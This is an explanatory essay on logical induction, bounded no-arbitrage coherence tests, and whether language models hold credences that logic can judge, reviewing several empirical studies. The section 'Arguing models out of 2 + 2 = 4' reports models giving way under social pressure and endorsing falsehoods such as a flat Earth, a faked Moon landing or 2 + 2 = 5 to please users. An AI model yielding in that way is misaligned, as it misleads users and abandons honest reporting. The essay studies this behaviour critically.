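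Some traders profit without knowing any mathematics. If the market always prices A at $0.70 and "not A" at $0.60, a trader can sell a share of each every day and gain 30 cents each time. *Logical Induction* also describes a trader who buys ten shares of one sentence at 20 cents and ten of another at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the process proves that at least one of the sentences is true, the shares are worth at least $10, even if the process never proves either sentence individually.

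### How the algorithm sets its prices

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists for every process of this kind and give an algorithm for one. The algorithm starts from a list of all efficient traders, which a program can produce by pairing every program with every polynomial time limit and stopping any run that exceeds its limit.

On day n the algorithm considers the first n traders on the list. It gives each of them budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and shrinks any order that could lose more than the budget. It adds all the orders together to form one combined trader, halving the weight for each step down the list and for each extra dollar of budget. If any trader on the list could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, because it always includes a fixed fraction of that trader's orders and can lose at most $2 in total on the others.

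The algorithm then looks for prices at which the combined trader gains almost nothing. In an invented example, there is one sentence, priced at p, and two traders of equal weight. The first orders 0.9 − p shares and the second orders 1.2 − 2p, where a negative number means selling. Together they order 2.1 − 3p shares, which is zero when p = 0.70. At that price, the first buys 0.2 of a share and the second sells 0.2.

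With many sentences, an order for one may depend on the prices of the others. Because the traders are continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem still guarantees prices at which the combined trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it can't make a profit. The algorithm searches through lists of fractions until it finds prices close enough to these that the combined trader gains at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n, whichever sentences are true. The combined trader's total gain is then less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ... = $1, so it doesn't exploit the market, and neither does any trader on the list.

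### What a logical inductor achieves

Most of the theorems in *Logical Induction* have the same kind of proof. If a logical inductor's prices lacked some desirable property, an efficient trader could exploit them, so the prices must have that property.

The price of every sentence converges to a single value. If a price kept moving from below $0.40 to above $0.60 and back, a trader could buy low and sell high, making at least 20 cents each time. The settled prices are also coherent. Every theorem has a settled price of 1, by the argument about 8,191, and the settled prices of a sentence and its negation add to 1.

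Sentences that the theory can neither prove nor disprove end up with prices strictly between 0 and 1. The price of such a sentence can't fall to 0 because a trader could spend 50 cents on a share when the price drops below 50 cents, 25 cents on another when it drops below 25 cents, and so on. The trader would never spend more than $1 in total. If the price fell to 0, it would collect an unlimited number of shares, and nothing would ever rule out their being worth $1 each.

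A logical inductor also eventually assigns high prices to theorems that have not yet been proved. If an efficient program writes out a series of theorems, one a day, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches $1 as n grows, however long the proofs are. For example, suppose a very slow program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this. Running the program proves it for any particular input, but the run might take a million days. For large enough n, a logical inductor will price "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2" close to $1 by day n, long before the run finishes. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy, who could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

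The prices also soon come to respect logical relations between sentences. For the same slow program, the prices for "the output is 0", "the output is 1" and "the output is 2" will add up to about $1 by day n, even if the market can't yet price the right one higher than the others. If exactly three of seven sentences must be true, their prices will add up to about $3. Reasoners with limited computation can therefore be consistent about a question well before they know the answer, as long as an efficient program can write out the relations between the sentences.

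When no efficient method can find a useful pattern in a sequence of sentences, a logical inductor's prices approach the overall frequency of true sentences in it. The inductor will therefore give a probability of about 0.1 to "this digit of π is a 7" for suitably distant digits, if those digits are hard to predict. If the leading digits of the towers of 3 are also hard to predict, it will give a probability of about 0.301 to a leading 1. Its probabilities also become coherent in the limit, and achieving both properties together was a goal of the 2015 paper.

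To check calibration, suppose the price of the nth sentence on day n is near $0.80 on infinitely many days. If the share of those sentences that are true converges, it converges to about 80%, but it may never converge. *Logical Induction* gives an example in which sentences come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. All the sentences in a group have the same truth value, which depends on whether some remote digit of π is even. A reasoner who can't predict the digits should give every sentence a probability of 0.5. But if the group of a million is true, at least 90% of the sentences so far are true, and the reasoner looks badly calibrated. If the next group, of ten million, is false, at least 90% of the sentences so far are false, and the reasoner looks badly calibrated in the opposite direction. A benchmark would have the same problem if many of its questions depended on a single fact.

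### Why a table of answers cannot test the criterion

All these guarantees are about the long run. A logical inductor provably remains one after any change to its prices on finitely many days. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of setting every price to 0 on day 23.

No finite table of answers can confirm or refute the claim that a language model is a logical inductor. Suppose researchers ask a model for its probabilities on a million mathematical statements over a thousand days. A logical inductor would still satisfy the criterion if its probabilities for the first thousand days were replaced with the model's answers, however bad they were. And a model that gave excellent answers for those thousand days might still violate the criterion later, for example by assigning "8,191 is prime" a probability of 0.6 from day 1,001 onwards.

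It would help to know by what day a theorem's price must be close to $1, but no program can compute such a deadline. Suppose a program could compute, for any sentence and any threshold below $1, a day after which the price would stay above the threshold if the sentence were a theorem. We could then search for a proof of the sentence while watching its price. If the sentence were a theorem, the search would eventually find a proof. If it were not, its price would settle below $1, and so would be below some threshold after that threshold's deadline had passed. This would decide which sentences are theorems, which Church and Turing showed to be impossible.

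Once training has ended, a model whose readout always gives the same probability for the same sentence is not a logical inductor. A logical inductor's probabilities become coherent in the limit, so probabilities that never change would have to be coherent already. No program can compute such probabilities for all of arithmetic. One could instead count longer reasoning time as later days of the inductor's process, but an experiment would still cover only finitely many days.

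The theory also leaves part of Hacking's problem unsolved. A logical inductor can assign probability 0.91 to a claim about the value of an arbitrary digit of π today, as long as it doesn't keep making mistakes of a kind that an efficient trader can exploit. The criterion restricts how a reasoner treats long sequences of questions, so it gives very little help in deciding how confident to be in a single conjecture now.

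Another limitation concerns universal claims. If Goldbach's conjecture is true but Peano arithmetic can't prove it, a logical inductor over Peano arithmetic will never become certain of it, however many even numbers it checks. This violates Gaifman's condition. The violation is hard to count against logical induction in particular, because no method that a program can approximate can both satisfy the condition and be coherent in the limit.

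The algorithm is far too slow to be practical. It searches through possible price lists by brute force, and there is no obvious way to focus it on a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture. Garrabrant and colleagues write that logical inductors "are not intended for practical use". They compare their work to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which no computer can carry out but which uses the same basic idea as many practical methods for combining predictions. They suggest that a version with a narrow subject, very fast traders and approximate prices might work well, but they did not test one. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Demski and Garrabrant still listed logical uncertainty among the major open problems in understanding how an agent can model a world larger than itself.

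### Limiting the size of the bets

A finite test needs a different restriction on the traders. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) limits the number of statements in a set of bets and considers a single moment instead of an endless series of days.

The starting point is a finite list of statements, the model's credence q in each, and the set of worlds, meaning the combinations of truth values that are logically possible. A book is a set of bets that buys x shares of each statement at the model's prices, with negative x for selling. The sizes of the bets add up to at most 1. The guaranteed profit is the profit in the worst world:

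minimum over worlds of Σ x · (truth value − q).

The model's exploitability is the largest guaranteed profit that any book can make. It equals the distance to coherence, which is the smallest t such that changing each credence by at most t can make the whole set coherent. For the credences of 0.7 and 0.6 in the earlier betting example, both are 0.15.

Dragonevskiy then allows only books with bets on at most k statements, which must be related by some rule of inference. With k = 2, a book can contain bets on a statement and its negation, or on the same statement in two question formats. With k = 3, it can also contain bets on statements related by rules such as conjunction, which relates A, B and "A and B".

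A model can pass when bets are limited to two statements but fail when they can include three. Suppose it gives 0.7 to A, 0.7 to B and 0.2 to "A and B", and always gives a negation the remaining probability. No book with two of these statements makes a guaranteed profit. But if A and B each have a probability of 0.7, "A and B" must have a probability of at least 0.4. A trader can sell a share of A and a share of B and buy a share of "A and B", which brings in 0.7 + 0.7 − 0.2 = $1.20. The trader owes at most $1, whichever statements are true, and so gains at least 20 cents. If the three bets are scaled down to total one share, the guaranteed profit is about 6.7 cents.

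The ladder theorem has three parts:

- The exploitability at size k is the largest distance to coherence within any permitted group of at most k statements.
- It can only stay the same or grow as k increases, and it reaches the full exploitability when a book may use every statement.
- For a fixed k, the time needed to check it grows only polynomially with the number of statements, whereas checking full coherence is NP-complete.

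A list of 1,000 statements contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples. Three statements have at most eight combinations of truth values, so a computer can easily check every pair and triple.

Little of the mathematics is new, as Dragonevskiy acknowledges. Mark Schervish and colleagues were measuring incoherence by guaranteed losses in 2002, and Glauber De Bona and Marcelo Finger showed in 2015 that this agrees with measuring it by distance. The successive approximations to full coherence come from work on optimization, including a 1990 method by Hanif Sherali and Warren Adams. The idea of judging a reasoner by whether limited traders can exploit it comes from logical induction. The paper's contribution is to match each limit on the traders with one of these approximations and to use the result to grade language models.

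Dragonevskiy's stronger conclusion, that any reasoner with limited computation can be coherent only up to some level, does not follow from the theorem. It may be hard to check whether an arbitrary set of credences is coherent, but some coherent sets are easy to produce. If the basic statements are logically independent, a program can assume that all of them are false, work out the truth value of every compound statement, and answer 0 or 1 accordingly. Its credences are perfectly coherent and take very little time to compute, though they may have nothing to do with the truth. The paper also predicts that a model trained against books of size k will become coherent on new examples up to that size but not beyond it. Its experiments gave mixed support for this prediction.

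For necessary truths, the main difficulty is deciding which worlds to include. The fast check assumes that the experimenter already knows which combinations of truth values are possible in each small group. Logical form is enough to determine these for a statement and its negation, or for a conjunction and its parts, but not for an unsolved problem in arithmetic. If the experimenter uses logical form alone, a model that gives 0.5 to "8,191 is prime" and 0.5 to its negation passes the test at k = 2. For the model to fail, the experimenter has to exclude the worlds in which 8,191 is not prime, which requires first checking by division that it is prime.

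## Whether a language model has credences that logic can judge

Dragonevskiy's test can show that a bookmaker would profit from the numbers a model produces. But a random number generator would fail the same test without being irrational. Failing the test counts against a model's reasoning only if the model's numbers are credences, or close enough to credences for the same rules to apply.

### When the rules of coherence apply

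Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, distinguish irrational things from arational ones. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because they break rules that apply to them, whereas a toaster is arational because no such rules apply to it. Hofweber and colleagues argue that whether a language model is arational depends on how its developers trained it.

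Their argument starts from the idea that a false belief is defective, even if it is useful. Someone who falsely believes they are the head chef of a French restaurant is making a mistake, even if the belief improves their cooking, while someone who only imagines it is not. Carrying accurate information is not enough for belief. Tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife, but the snow doesn't believe anything.

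In pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, developers adjust the network until its next-token probabilities match a huge body of text. Hofweber and colleagues grant that the network may represent the world in order to do this. But they argue that such a representation only has to help predict text, so there would be nothing wrong with a simple, false picture of the world if it predicted the text better than a true one. They conclude that a purely pre-trained model has no beliefs and, because its training text contradicts itself, no obligation to be coherent. If the text is contradictory enough, the model may assign both a claim and its negation a probability above 0.5 without violating any norm that applies to it.

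Later training can change this. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and developers adjust the network to produce higher-rated ones. If the raters reward truth, the network's internal states can acquire the function of being true, and so become beliefs. Contradictory beliefs can't all be true, so coherence rules apply to them, and Joyce's accuracy argument extends the rules to credences. Hofweber and colleagues think that a camera could have the same effect, as could training text that developers chose because it was true, but not text that merely happened to be true.

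The boundary between the two kinds of model is less clear than this suggests. Raters reward what they think is true, as Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge. In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out that a system's goal doesn't determine how the system achieves it. Natural selection favoured reproduction, but humans still track the truth in many areas. Herrmann and Levinstein use this example against the claim that a text predictor can't have beliefs, but it also creates a difficulty for Hofweber and colleagues. If humans can have beliefs even though evolution rewarded only reproduction, the same might be true of a network pre-trained only to predict text. Anyone who rejects this comparison has to explain how human beliefs acquired truth as their standard in a way that a pre-trained network's states could not.

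Even when the rules clearly apply, Joyce's argument doesn't help a model or a person who hasn't worked the theorem out. A model that has to say in one word whether 8,191 is prime can do only a fixed amount of computation before answering, so it is in much the same position as Savage's bettor.

### The Minimal Assent Connection

Hofweber and colleagues define a model's credence in p using its answers to the question "Is it the case that p?" They add up the probabilities of all the answers that assent, such as "yes", "yeah" and "I couldn't agree more", and call the total as(p). The total for answers that dissent, such as "no" and "never", is ds(p). The credence is then

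cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p)).

They call this the Minimal Assent Connection. The table applies it to an invented model.

| Question | Assent | Dissent | Other answers | Credence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it the case that 8,191 is prime? | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80 |
| Is it the case that 8,191 is not prime? | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.28 / 0.70 = 0.40 |

In practice, researchers can count only "yes" and "no". This is the token-level readout again, but Hofweber and colleagues treat it as an approximation of the model's credence. If researchers use a longer list of answers, they have to avoid counting the same reply twice, because the probability that a reply begins with "yes" already includes replies that begin with "yes, of course".

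The two credences in the table add up to 1.20. If dissent from p counted as assent to not-p, the credence in "8,191 is not prime" would be 0.20 and the total would be 1. But every model would then satisfy negation complementarity, however it answered the second question. Hofweber and colleagues therefore leave the equation as(not-p) = ds(p) out of their definition and call it "at best a norm of rationality". People can have credences that break the axioms, and a definition that ruled this out for models would make it impossible to detect when a model's credences are incoherent.

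The equation is stricter than negation complementarity. Suppose the second question had instead produced 0.10 assent, 0.40 dissent and 0.50 evasion. The credence would be 0.20, so the two credences would add up to 1, but the 0.10 assent would not equal the 0.15 dissent on the first question. A model can break the equation just by evading one question more often than the other, so a test of complementarity should compare the credences.

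"8,191 is prime" and "2 + 2 = 4" are logically equivalent if only mathematical possibilities count, but the experimenter has to ask about one or the other, and a model may respond differently to each. The formula therefore gives credences in sentences, and a model can also break the rule that equivalent sentences should have equal credences.

Keeling and Street consider a principle with the same formula and reject it. Answers such as "probably", "perhaps" and "unsure" express an attitude to p, but the formula discards them along with irrelevant answers. If a model gives "probably" a probability of 0.90, "yes" 0.03 and "no" 0.01, the formula yields a credence of 0.75 from only 4% of the distribution. Hofweber and colleagues exclude hedges deliberately because they want to ask whether a model's hedges match its credences, which would be circular if the hedges helped determine those credences.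 This is a good reason to leave hedges out of the formula, but it doesn't make 0.75 a reliable figure.

Keeling and Street also object that a model's probabilities can change when an experimenter rewords a question without changing its meaning, for example by asking whether it is true that David Fincher directed *Fight Club* instead of whether he directed it. Any formula that calculates a credence from one wording favours that wording arbitrarily. Calling the differing probabilities incoherent leaves open which one is the model's credence.

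The formula also assumes that a "yes" expresses belief. Hofweber and colleagues say that it covers only "revealed belief" and would fail for a model that lied. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether models recognize the link between assertion and belief in other speakers. They used sentences such as "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is", which could be true but sound absurd when asserted (Moore's paradox). Twelve models mostly judged these sentences to make less sense than ordinary ones but more than contradictions, as people do. When the speaker was reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, the models accepted the sentences more often, by 40 percentage points on average, or 53 when the models reasoned before answering.

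However, the models' judgments about what a speaker might believe did not match what they chose to say in the speaker's position. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku 5.5 mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning. They may have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences, which would not show that their own "yes" expresses a belief.

### What would make an internal state a belief

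Keeling and Street argue that researchers who attribute credences to language models generally mean it literally. They think it is plausible that models have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive. They also argue that even if models do have credences, current methods may not measure them accurately.

Keeling and Street defend the literal reading on the grounds that researchers want honest models, and distinguish a model that reports its own confidence from one that imitates a well-calibrated person. The best argument they find that models have credences is that this would explain some of what models can do, such as moving through a simulated space by text commands and then describing it. But statistical patterns in language might explain this too. A probe that can predict from a model's internal activations whether a statement is true is not enough to show that the model has credences.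 They point out that the probe would also work if the model had desires whose strength was correlated with the truth.

Researchers can elicit a person's credences by paying for accurate forecasts, but a model can't receive the money, and money may not motivate it. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore look for an internal representation of truth and propose four conditions that would narrow the candidates. A representation can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

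| Condition | What it requires | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The representation matches the truth on questions the model should be able to answer | Other properties, such as "true and easy to check online", may match it equally well |
| Coherence | It roughly obeys the probability axioms and gives reworded sentences the same value | Truth in some other possible world is just as coherent as truth in this one |
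| Uniformity | The same method of reading it works for cities, numbers and other subjects | Some models seem to represent truth differently in affirmative and negative sentences |
| Use | The model's output depends on it in the way that actions depend on beliefs | Nobody knows the network's overall algorithm well enough to say what to expect |

Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes for accuracy alone. When Herrmann and Levinstein added negated sentences to one set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. To test whether a model uses a representation, a researcher can edit it and watch the output. In a hypothetical example from Herrmann and Levinstein, a model's representation of "75 is bigger than 50" is changed from true to false. If the model then tells someone who wants to save money to buy a $75 record player instead of a $50 one, this is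 evidence that it was using the representation as a belief.

Herrmann and Levinstein treat coherence as partly what makes a state a belief, while Hofweber and colleagues treat it as a rule that a believer can break. If a model gave a probability of 0.9 to every statement and to its negation, it would have badly incoherent credences under the Minimal Assent Connection, but it would barely have beliefs at all under Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions. One can combine the views by treating mild incoherence as irrationality and severe incoherence as a lack of belief, but neither paper specifies where the boundary lies.

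In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) looked for beliefs in behaviour by testing whether one hidden number could explain many different outputs. They used 500 cases each from kidney disease screening, the deception game Werewolf and forecasts of social science experiments. For each case they asked a model 16 questions about the same unknown fact, including requests for a probability, offers of bets and practical decisions. They inferred the hidden number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest.

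For the most capable models, these predictions ordered pairs of cases correctly roughly 80% to 95% of the time, but they were much less accurate for weaker models. For the most capable models, a single stated probability was more than 90% as useful for prediction as the number inferred from all the other answers.

This is good evidence that something like a credence guides the answers of strong models, at least on contingent questions. It provides little evidence about logic, because all 16 questions in each case concerned the same fact, and none compared a statement with, for example, a conjunction that included it. The main analysis also fitted a separate threshold for each decision, so a model told to act at a probability of 33% could consistently act at 20% and still count as predictable. Smolin and Wilder checked the thresholds separately, and the strongest of the three models they plotted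 came closest to following its instructions.

### Sampling frequencies and the source of a violation

Many studies infer a language model's confidence from repeated samples. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, spell out the assumption behind this, which they call sampling faithfulness. The assumption is that the model's probability of giving each answer equals its credence that the answer is correct.

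There is no general reason to expect the frequency with which a model gives an answer to match its confidence in that answer. Suppose a person is 70% confident that a number is prime and wants to be right as often as possible. They should always answer "prime", which gives them a 70% chance of being right. Answering "prime" only 70% of the time would lower the chance to 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. Training that rewards only correct answers therefore pushes sampling frequencies towards 0 and 1, whatever the underlying confidence. Pre-training doesn't do this, because its usual penalty is strictly proper and so favours accurate probabilities, but these are probabilities about text rather than about whether a mathematical claim is true.

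According to Hofweber and colleagues, training for truth can make a model subject to the rules of coherence. But the same training may stop the probability of "yes" from measuring how strongly the model believes something, which is a problem for the Minimal Assent Connection. A model with a credence of 0.7 that had learned to answer correctly as often as possible would almost always say "yes", so the Minimal Assent Connection would give it a credence near 1. How far real training has this effect is an empirical question.

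The sampling settings matter too. One of them is temperature, and the lower it is, the more strongly the software favours likely tokens. Keeling and Street suggest that a temperature of 1 is the least arbitrary choice, because developers typically use it in training. Matta and colleagues sampled at 0.5.

Lowering the temperature can make coherent probabilities incoherent. Suppose that at temperature 1 a model answers "yes" with probability 0.8 for A, 0.8 for an unrelated statement B, and 0.64 for "A and B", and otherwise answers "no". These probabilities are coherent because 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Halving the temperature squares the odds of each answer. Odds of 4 to 1 become 16 to 1, so 0.8 becomes 0.941, and 0.64 becomes 0.760. The product rule now requires 0.941 × 0.941 = 0.886 for "A and B", about 0.126 more than the sampled frequency. The probabilities of a statement and its negation still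 sum to 1, since 0.8 and 0.2 become 0.941 and 0.059.

Matta and colleagues accept that a violation measured by sampling may come either from incoherent credences or from a failure of their assumption. To distinguish the two, they check whether the measured confidence stays the same when the question or answer is reworded. If a readout passes this check and still breaks a probability rule, they attribute the violation to the model's beliefs. However, halving the temperature would affect every wording of A in the same way, so the readout in the example could cause the violation and still pass the check. A readout that always reported 1 would also pass, and Matta and colleagues warn about this kind of uninformative pass.

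Matta and colleagues note that numbers that break the rules of probability are unsuitable for any use that needs coherent probabilities, whether the fault lies in the model or the readout. But where the fault lies matters a great deal for a claim about the model's rationality.

### One model, many authors

Pre-training text comes from a huge number of people who disagree, and a model can continue text in any of their voices. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, discuss the view that a pre-trained model is a simulator that can produce many characters, such as a knowledgeable physician or a paranoid conspiracy theorist. If this view is right, the model may have no credences of its own.

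Mixing authors does not by itself produce incoherence. Suppose one author gives 0.9 to p and 0.1 to its negation, and another gives 0.3 and 0.7. Their averages are 0.6 and 0.4, which still add up to 1. Trouble arises if the wording changes the mixture. If the negated question gives the second author three-quarters of the weight, the credence in the negation becomes 0.55, and the total is 1.15. (A theorem about training text from mixed authors makes the conditions for coherence more precise.)

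Beckmann and Butlin think the simulator view underestimates how stable some characters are. Later training concentrates a model's behaviour on one persona, the helpful assistant. In one study they describe, Gemma 2 27B played 275 roles, and four dimensions accounted for 70% of the variation in its internal activations between roles. Beckmann and Butlin consider several possible owners for a belief, including the model as a whole, the model within a single conversation, and a persona. They defend the model within a single conversation as a candidate because the network carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, but they also find persona-based views promising. They also cite Lampinen and colleagues' finding that an internal direction separating true claims from false ones depends on the persona.

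This answers part of the objection. A model that calls 91 prime while playing a confused pupil, and composite while acting as the assistant, doesn't necessarily have contradictory beliefs, just as a novelist doesn't necessarily share a character's mistakes. But this explanation doesn't apply when the model contradicts itself as the assistant, unless the questions themselves cause a change of persona.

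Logic is harder to apply across separate runs of the same model. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case five times, then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. With a theorem, one run might do the trial divisions correctly while another makes a mistake. Matta and colleagues maintain that answers to related questions must follow the probability rules even when the questions are asked in separate conversations. That is right if the credences belong to the model as a whole. If they belong to a single conversation, a test should ask about a statement and its negation after the same reasoning.

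### What needs measurement

We can establish by argument that incoherence is a fault in states whose function is to be true, but not whether a particular course of training gave a model's states that function or whether a readout measures those states.

Hofweber and colleagues add that most models have had both kinds of training, which makes incoherence hard to interpret. A model that contradicts itself may be irrational, or it may be correctly reproducing contradictions in its training text. To tell these apart, they propose training new models on text with a known amount of incoherence. They report that in one such experiment, a model's internal probabilities tracked the degree of incoherence in its training text, which they take as a sign that the norms of rationality have an effect.

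But a model that only matched its training text would produce the same result. A better test would be to train a copy of such a model for truthfulness and check whether the copy became more coherent than the original on statements that the extra training had not covered.

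## Direct tests on tautologies and arithmetic

The simplest way to test whether language models are nearly certain of necessary truths would be to ask them for probabilities on hundreds of theorems, tautologies and sums, but researchers do not appear to have published such a test for an ordinary chat model. Existing evidence suggests that models are very confident, but not always fully certain, of familiar necessary truths, and that a persistent user can get some of them to abandon even 2 + 2 = 4.

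### Three obvious truths

*From Scalars to Tensors* (Mason, 2026) studies how models describe different kinds of uncertainty. Each model scored statements from 0 to 1 on truth, falsity and indeterminacy (how far the truth value is unknown or inherently uncertain), and the three scores did not have to sum to 1. The model also had to list its "losses", the things it could not evaluate, and rate the severity of each. The five main statements were all uncertain or puzzling, such as "This sentence is false" and "It will rain in New York tomorrow".

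Any model might produce limitations because a prompt asks for them, so Mason used the same prompt on "2+2=4", "All bachelors are unmarried" and "It is raining or it is not raining". Mason calls all three tautologies, although only the last is true by its logical form alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick each scored every statement three times, for a total of 27 calls.

| Average per answer | Uncertain statements (125 calls, five models) | Obvious truths (27 calls, three models) |
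|---|---|---|
| Indeterminacy | 0.739 | 0.031 |
| Severity of the worst loss | 0.740 | 0.101 |
| Number of losses | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The models clearly treated the obvious truths differently, but Claude never gave any of them a truth score of 1. It gave "2+2=4" an indeterminacy of 0.05, for example. The prompt may explain this more simply than a refusal like Yudkowsky's to be certain of arithmetic. It included the instruction "You MUST declare at least one loss", and a model that has to name a limitation has a reason to leave room for it in the scores. DeepSeek met the requirement with a single loss of minimum severity.

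Mason also ran a version without this requirement, but only on the five uncertain statements. Another prompt asked for probabilities of "yes" and "no" that sum to 1, which is much closer to asking for a credence, but Mason did not try it on the obvious truths either.

The control has no false statements, so it can't rule out that the models would give a low indeterminacy to any short arithmetical claim, including "2+2=5". It also has no obvious contingent truths, such as "Paris is in France". If that statement also had an indeterminacy of 0.03, the low scores would reflect how obvious the statements are rather than their necessity.

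### Arguing models out of 2 + 2 = 4

*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, 2026) tested whether models hold on to basic claims under pressure. Each conversation began with the false claim that the Earth is flat, that the Apollo landing was fake, that Barcelona is the capital of Spain, that evolution is false, or that 2 + 2 = 5. Once the model had rejected the claim, the user challenged the model up to 20 times. The user appealed to friendship and trust, argued that a model has no way to check its training data, used the model's earlier concessions against it, or criticized how it argued. None of the challenges included evidence about the claim itself.

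The tests covered eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, and eight successors available in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. All of them eventually gave way, the older models usually within three to eight turns. Some of the newer models resisted the appeals to friendship that had worked before, and gave way only after arguments about whether they could know anything at all.

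In the arithmetic examples, DeepSeek Chat and Claude Sonnet 3.7 defended 2 + 2 = 4 at first, then withdrew it when the user pressed them to apply their earlier concessions about knowledge and certainty to arithmetic. In the empirical examples, Gemini and DeepSeek Reasoner accepted that Barcelona is the capital of Spain after the user persuaded them that friends should trust each other. GPT-4o called it "reasonable" to accept that the Moon landing was faked after conceding that it had no real knowledge.

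Sokol and colleagues chose these examples as illustrations. They acknowledge that, with only one claim per subject, they cannot tell whether models defended the arithmetic claim more firmly than the geography claim because of its subject or because of something specific to that claim.

The results also don't show how often models give way, because a model counted as giving way if it endorsed the falsehood or suspended judgment in any of five conversations. If each conversation had 20 turns and a model had an independent 2% chance of lapsing on each turn, the chance of at least one lapse in five conversations would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. Real turns are not independent, since each builds on the last, but the example shows how every model tested could count as giving way even if lapses were rare.

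It is also unclear what can be inferred from a lapse about a model's credence, because a model can withdraw 2 + 2 = 4 to please the user without becoming less confident of it. If its confidence did fall, the model either was not certain to begin with or did not follow the axioms, under which no evidence can lower a credence of 1. Sokol and colleagues excluded openly hypothetical answers but could not detect pretence that was not stated in the answer.

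If the withdrawals were sincere, the models made a worse mistake than falling slightly short of certainty. One of the challenges included a demand for "50% credence" or suspension of judgment. The possibility of bad training data might justify a small doubt about arithmetic, but nothing close to even odds on 2 + 2 = 4.

### Underconfidence on easy questions

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, which psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models for this effect in a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. Across six sets of questions, the models' stated confidence averaged 88%, while their accuracy averaged 79%.

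One of these sets, LifeEval, varies the difficulty but keeps the type of question the same. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Michael and colleagues calculated the correct probability from US life tables. For the one-year range, the models stated 34.2% on average, while the correct figure was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, they stated 80.5%, while the correct figure was 92.0%.

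A common explanation of the effect is that confidence is a noisy signal of accuracy and changes less than accuracy does as questions get harder. This predicts some underconfidence about simple arithmetic. If a model is always right about sums like 2 + 2 = 4, noise can only push its confidence below the correct value of 1. For example, stated probabilities spread evenly between 0.90 and 1 would average 0.95, which is five percentage points too low. LifeEval can't test this prediction, because lifespans are contingent and even a perfect forecaster would be unsure of them.

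Another of the six sets comes closer to a direct test of logic. It uses puzzles from the US law school admission test, which list conditions, such as who can speak on which day, and ask what is compatible with them. Whether a schedule satisfies the conditions is a matter of logic. Four models got more than 95% of these puzzles right. The table compares their results with those on SciQ, a set of science questions on which they were about equally accurate.

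| Model | Science: correct | Science: stated confidence | Logic: correct | Logic: stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.6% | 93.4% | 95.3% | 99.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.6% | 95.4% | 96.5% | 98.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 93.4% | 96.5% | 97.5% |
| o3 | 98.1% | 82.7% | 96.5% | 81.5% |

All four models were underconfident about science, but only o3 was underconfident about logic, and it was equally cautious in both subjects. The other three were more confident in their deductions than in their scientific answers, even though their deductions were slightly less accurate. Underconfidence on easy questions therefore doesn't seem to extend automatically to logic.

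This comparison is suggestive at best. Michael and colleagues removed the logic puzzles that some model had failed to answer properly, which left only 86, so each puzzle accounts for 1.2 percentage points. The overconfidence of the two Gemini models equals about one puzzle each. The other seven models got only 29% to 45% of the puzzles right, with average confidence between 64% and 90%, so models' confidence about logic clearly isn't always well founded.

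### Larger tests that come close

*When the Right Answer Is Missing* (Zhong, Li and Lai, 2026) comes closest to testing a model's credences across many sums. It tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities for set questions instead of writing text, on 100 problems with three proposed answers each. In one condition, all three answers were wrong. For example, the proposed answers to 674 + 27 − 60, which equals 641, were 639, 642 and 644.

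Jev judged each proposed answer in two formats with the same wording, a yes/no question and a choice between "true" and "false". To succeed on a problem, it had to give all three wrong answers a probability below 0.5. It did so on 99% of the problems in the yes/no format but only 27% in the true/false format. For 674 + 27 − 60, it accepted the wrong answer 639 in one format and rejected it in the other.

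Even in the true/false format, Jev usually gave correct answers higher probabilities than wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.985, but many of its probabilities for false sums were far too high. Zhong and colleagues mainly report decisions and rankings, so their results don't show how close Jev's probabilities for true sums were to 1. Li and colleagues cite an earlier finding that Jev's probabilities come in steps of 0.01 and never reached 0 in 2.4 million answers. Jev may therefore be unable to give even a contradiction a probability of 0, as the axioms of probability require.

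Jev also did worse on problems that required more calculation. In a separate test in the yes/no format, it rejected all the wrong answers on 92% of problems with two operations but on only 66% of those with five. When Zhong and colleagues supplied the result of the calculation, Jev made no mistakes in either format. We would expect these results if Jev's doubts about arithmetic came from limited computation.

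Another large study, *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), trained GPT-3 to answer elementary mathematics problems and state its confidence. Like the consistency-level score, this stated confidence measures how sure the model is of its own answer, which may be wrong, rather than its credence in a given truth.

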